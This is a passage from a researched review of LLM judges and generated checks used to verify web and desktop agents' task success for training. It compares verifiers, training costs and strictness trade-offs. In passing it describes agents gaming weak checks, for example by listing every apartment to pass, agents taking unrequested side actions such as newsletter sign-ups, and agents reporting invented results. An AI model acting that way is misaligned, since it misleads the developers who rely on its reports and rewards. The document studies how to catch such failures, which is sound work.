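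Rosset and colleagues' results suggest that both the design and the model contribute to the advantage, although they conclude that only the design does. On the in-house part, $T-F$ is 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o and 0.46 on GPT-5.2. For the Universal Verifier, it is 0.52 on GPT-4o and 0.67 on GPT-5.2. The newer model adds about 0.15 with either design, and the better design adds about 0.21 with either model. On GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier still accepts 36% of failures, so the design alone does not bring the false positive rate close to zero.

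Both parts of the benchmark probably overstate the verifier's accuracy, for different reasons. Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier over dozens of experiments on the 140 in-house attempts, and the annotators who labelled those attempts followed the same guidelines that shaped its prompts. The older judges never received those guidelines. The published rates also imply that only about 59 of the in-house attempts were failures. Even if a judge accepted none of those 59, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

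The results on the Browserbase part use labels that raters revised after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against the raters' original labels, the verifier accepted 5% of failures and rejected 62% of successes. The false positive rate remains low, but the share of rejected successes is twice as high as with the revised labels. The true rates probably lie between those measured with the two sets of labels.

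Three of the paper's five authors, including Rosset, also helped build Fara-7B, the only agent in these tests. This does not seem to have made them score it leniently, since their verifier roughly halved Fara-7B's scores on two public benchmarks. A more likely problem is that the verifier fits the particular mistakes Fara-7B makes. The impossible corrected scores for the GPT-5 agent suggest that the verifier's error rates are quite different on a stronger agent.

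Rosset and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 try to design a judge on the same in-house attempts. Starting from blank prompts, it reached a kappa of about 0.55 in a day, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert after three weeks. Starting from the expert's version, it found further improvements. The most useful gave the judge its own rubric score before the final decision and required it to name a specific serious problem before failing an attempt that had scored 95% or more. But kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts, so a single run can't show whether a small change helped.

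### A cheap judge trained by expensive ones

In a typical case with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls for one verdict. It uses three to write the rubric, check it and score the text; 47 to rate the screenshots; ten to extract evidence; and five for the remaining steps. Many of the calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can rate the screenshots, so the delay and cost are less than 65 times those of a single call. Both are still far higher than for a simple judge.

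*OSReward* takes the opposite approach and trains a small model to give a good verdict in one call. Its creators built OS-Shepherd-9B from the open model Qwen3.5-9B in several steps:

1. They gathered attempts from agents built on five model families and added several public collections.
2. Several strong judges rated the attempts, seeing different numbers of screenshots.
3. They kept an attempt only if the judges nearly all agreed and none of the strongest ones dissented.
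4. The small model learned to imitate the verdicts and the written reasoning behind them, from about 97,000 examples.
5. Reinforcement learning then concentrated on false successes, using cases that the small model could already catch on some tries.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | OS-Shepherd-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all attempts | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Successes accepted | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Failures caught | 59.9% | 86.0% |
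| Accuracy, hard attempts | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Hard successes accepted | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Hard failures caught | 14.1% | 57.6% |

For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, these rates would raise precision from 38% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the benchmark, would reach 67%.

On the hard attempts, the trained model catches 44 percentage points more of the failures but accepts 31 points fewer of the successes. Its balanced accuracy rises only from 55.9% to 61.9%, so much of the 21-point gain in accuracy comes from rejecting more attempts on a set where 70% are failures. The same seems to happen on three older benchmarks, where *OSReward* reports higher failure recall but roughly flat balanced accuracy. The functional checks on those benchmarks also make errors, so the comparison is less reliable. A version with 35 billion parameters did little better than the 9-billion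 one.

Making a lenient judge stricter is still useful, because leniency is the main fault to correct before using it to filter training data. But changing the prompt or the cutoff can also make a judge somewhat stricter, so the seven-point rise in balanced accuracy on all attempts is better evidence that training taught the model to recognise failures.

### What 51,200 verdicts cost

*OSReward* calculates the price of judging a modest reinforcement learning run. With 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, the run requires 51,200 verdicts.

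| Judge | Cost of 51,200 verdicts | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About $4,000 | 7.8 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | About $2,300 | 4.5 cents |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | About $68 | 0.13 cents |

The prices date from May 2026. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because elsewhere the paper gives a cost of about $100 for judging all 1,019 benchmark attempts. At that rate, 51,200 verdicts would cost about $5,000.

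A few thousand dollars per run is not much for a large company, but it could add up for an academic group that needs dozens of runs. At 65 calls per verdict, the Universal Verifier would make more than 3.3 million calls per run. With a new description for each attempt, Self-Grounded Verification would double the number of calls from 51,200 to 102,400. But the description depends only on the task and the first screenshot, so if the environment resets to the same state each time, a developer could reuse one description for all 16 attempts and add only 3,200 calls.

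### What happens to the disputed attempts

A developer could also clean an agent's training data with OS-Shepherd's agreement rule, which discarded roughly 15% of attempts. As a hypothetical example, suppose the judges agree on 850 of 1,000 attempts and mislabel 2% of those, while a majority vote would mislabel 40% of the other 150. Discarding the disputed attempts would remove 60 of the 77 wrong labels but only 15% of the data.

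The loss falls mostly on hard tasks. If 100 of the 1,000 attempts were at hard tasks and the judges disagreed on 60 of them, hard tasks would shrink from 10% of the data to under 5%. The remaining training data would contain fewer long tasks, unusual routes to the goal, and successes that leave no visible trace, which are often the attempts a developer most wants to keep.

The 17 remaining errors are ones that strong judges share, and most are probably failures that look like successes. A judge trained on such labels learns to count those failures as successes, and nothing in its training data can correct the mistake. For the same reason, a new judge's agreement with the panel that labeled its training data is poor evidence of accuracy. *OSReward* avoids this problem by testing OS-Shepherd against human labels.

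A small amount of human work could supplement an agreement filter. In the example, people could label the 60 disputed attempts at hard tasks, discard the other 90, and check a sample of the attempts on which the judges agreed.

### Information the agent doesn't have

All these designs extract more information from the same record. A pipeline can also give the judge information from outside the record, as Lù and Reddy did with their hints, but a model still decides whether the agent succeeded. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) replaces the judge with a program that a model writes together with the task.

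Their framework, VeriEnv, begins by copying a real website:

1. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of the site and builds a working version, including its database and a set of Python functions for querying it.
2. The coding agent opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them.
3. A model writes a task and a short program that finds the answer directly in the database.
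4. VeriEnv runs the program. If it works, the task should be possible, and its output becomes the standard for judging attempts.

One task asks for the name and lowest monthly price of the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted by price. The program gets the answer by running that search through the Python functions, while the agent in training has to find it by clicking through the site.

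When Zhou and colleagues tried generated checks in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet invented success conditions and had no database to test them against. VeriEnv would catch an invented web address or a missing product when it ran the checking program, before any agent tried the task. VeriEnv's coding model is also much stronger than Claude 3 Sonnet, so validation may not explain all of the improvement.

Running the program does not guarantee a correct check. In a human audit by Chae and colleagues, 90% of the tasks could be carried out, but only 76% of the checks correctly determined whether an agent had completed the task. The audit covered 30 tasks, so the true share of correct checks could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%. Checks were usually wrong because a database reset had filled the site with different random data, which left the check with an outdated answer. Chae and colleagues say rerunning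 the programs reliably finds and fixes such errors.

An outdated answer mostly causes correct attempts to fail, which is the less harmful kind of error in training data. A badly designed check can let wrong attempts pass. For example, if it only looks for the right apartment's name in the agent's answer, an agent could pass by listing every apartment in Columbus. Validation of this kind would miss the problem because the program would run without errors and the task would be possible.

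A wrong check can misjudge every attempt at its task in the same way, whereas a judge's errors are spread over individual attempts, so the 76% is not comparable to a judge's accuracy of 76%. A check that always passes admits every failed attempt at its task when used as a filter. In reinforcement learning, it has no effect if the training method compares attempts at the same task, because they all receive the same reward.

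*OSReward* describes a similar generator for some of OS-Shepherd's desktop tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro sees the prepared application and writes several tasks at a time, each with a Python check, a hint for a vision-language judge, or both. A second model reviews the tasks' quality, a filter removes near-duplicates, and the pipeline compiles and runs each Python check. These steps can catch broken code and some unclear tasks. To find checks that are too easy to pass, a developer would also have to run them on deliberately wrong outcomes, as the Scale AI researchers did with the altered office documents.

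VeriEnv spent an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site, including about 50 tasks, or roughly 7 cents per task. That is slightly less than the cost of one verdict from Claude Opus 4.8 at the prices above, and each task's generated check can grade any number of attempts at little extra cost. Judging 16 attempts at one task with Opus would cost about $1.25.

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on attempts that passed their checks. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and that of Llama 3.2 3B rose by 9 percentage points. Neither model had trained on copies of the test sites, so some of what they learned must carry over to other websites. The gains come from the whole pipeline, including the copied sites and new tasks, not just the checks.

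The approach works best when success is clearly recorded in a database. Sites that are useful for their live information are harder to copy, as are desktop programs as complicated as a video editor. The checks also cover only what their author thought of, so an agent could book the right hotel, sign the user up for an unrequested newsletter and still pass. A pipeline could use a generated check for the main result and a vision-language judge to look for side effects.

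### Choosing how strict to be

Most developers will still have to choose between a judge that accepts too many failures and one that rejects too many successes. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 accepted 73.0% of successes and 7.8% of failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97.5% of successes and 19.7% of failures. The table applies these rates to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

| | GPT-5.2 (strict) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lenient) |
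|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for 1,000 accepted successes | 6,850 | 5,130 |
| Failures accepted along with them | 430 | 810 |
| Successes accepted from 1,000 attempts | 146 | 195 |
| Failures accepted from 1,000 attempts | 62 | 158 |

When attempts are cheap, the developer can run more of them and use the strict judge to collect the same 1,000 successes with about 380 fewer failures. This takes about 1,720 extra attempts, or roughly 4.5 per avoided failure. If an attempt and its verdict cost 10 cents, avoiding a failure costs about 45 cents, which seems well worth paying.

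When attempts are scarce, perhaps because they need a real robot or a paid account, the developer has to make do with the 1,000. The strict judge now loses 49 successes to avoid 95 failures. Let $c$ be the harm from one accepted failure, measured as a fraction of the benefit from one accepted success. The strict judge is the better choice if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{T_L - T_S}{F_L - F_S}$$

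where $L$ and $S$ stand for the lenient and strict judges. For these two, the threshold is about 0.5, so the strict judge wins if an accepted failure does more than half as much harm as a success does good. If the agent succeeds half the time, the threshold rises to 2.1. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.11, and the strict judge is probably better even though successes are so precious. There are so many failures at that base rate that a lenient judge buries the few extra successes it saves.

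The training experiments on web agents don't provide a value for $c$, and it surely varies. An unnecessary detour copied from a failed attempt does little harm, while a habit of reporting invented results could do a great deal. The first success on a new kind of task is also more useful for training than the hundredth on an old one.

When attempts are scarce, a developer can avoid part of the dilemma by using the lenient judge first and having people check what it accepts. In the example, they would review 353 attempts instead of 1,000 and could keep up to 195 successes with few failures. Each label for *OSReward* took about 15 minutes, including later reviews, so at that rate the checking would take around 80 to 90 hours. Spending that much time makes sense for robot data but not for web attempts that cost 10 cents each.

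GPT-5.2 rejected 70% of the successes in the hard set, while Sonnet 4.6 rejected 9%. Running more attempts can't always replace the successes that a strict judge rejects. If the judge rejects every success that leaves no trace on the final screens, ten times as many attempts will still produce no accepted examples of that kind. Developers who use a strict judge should count the accepted attempts for each type of task and have a person check some of the rejected ones where the count is near zero.
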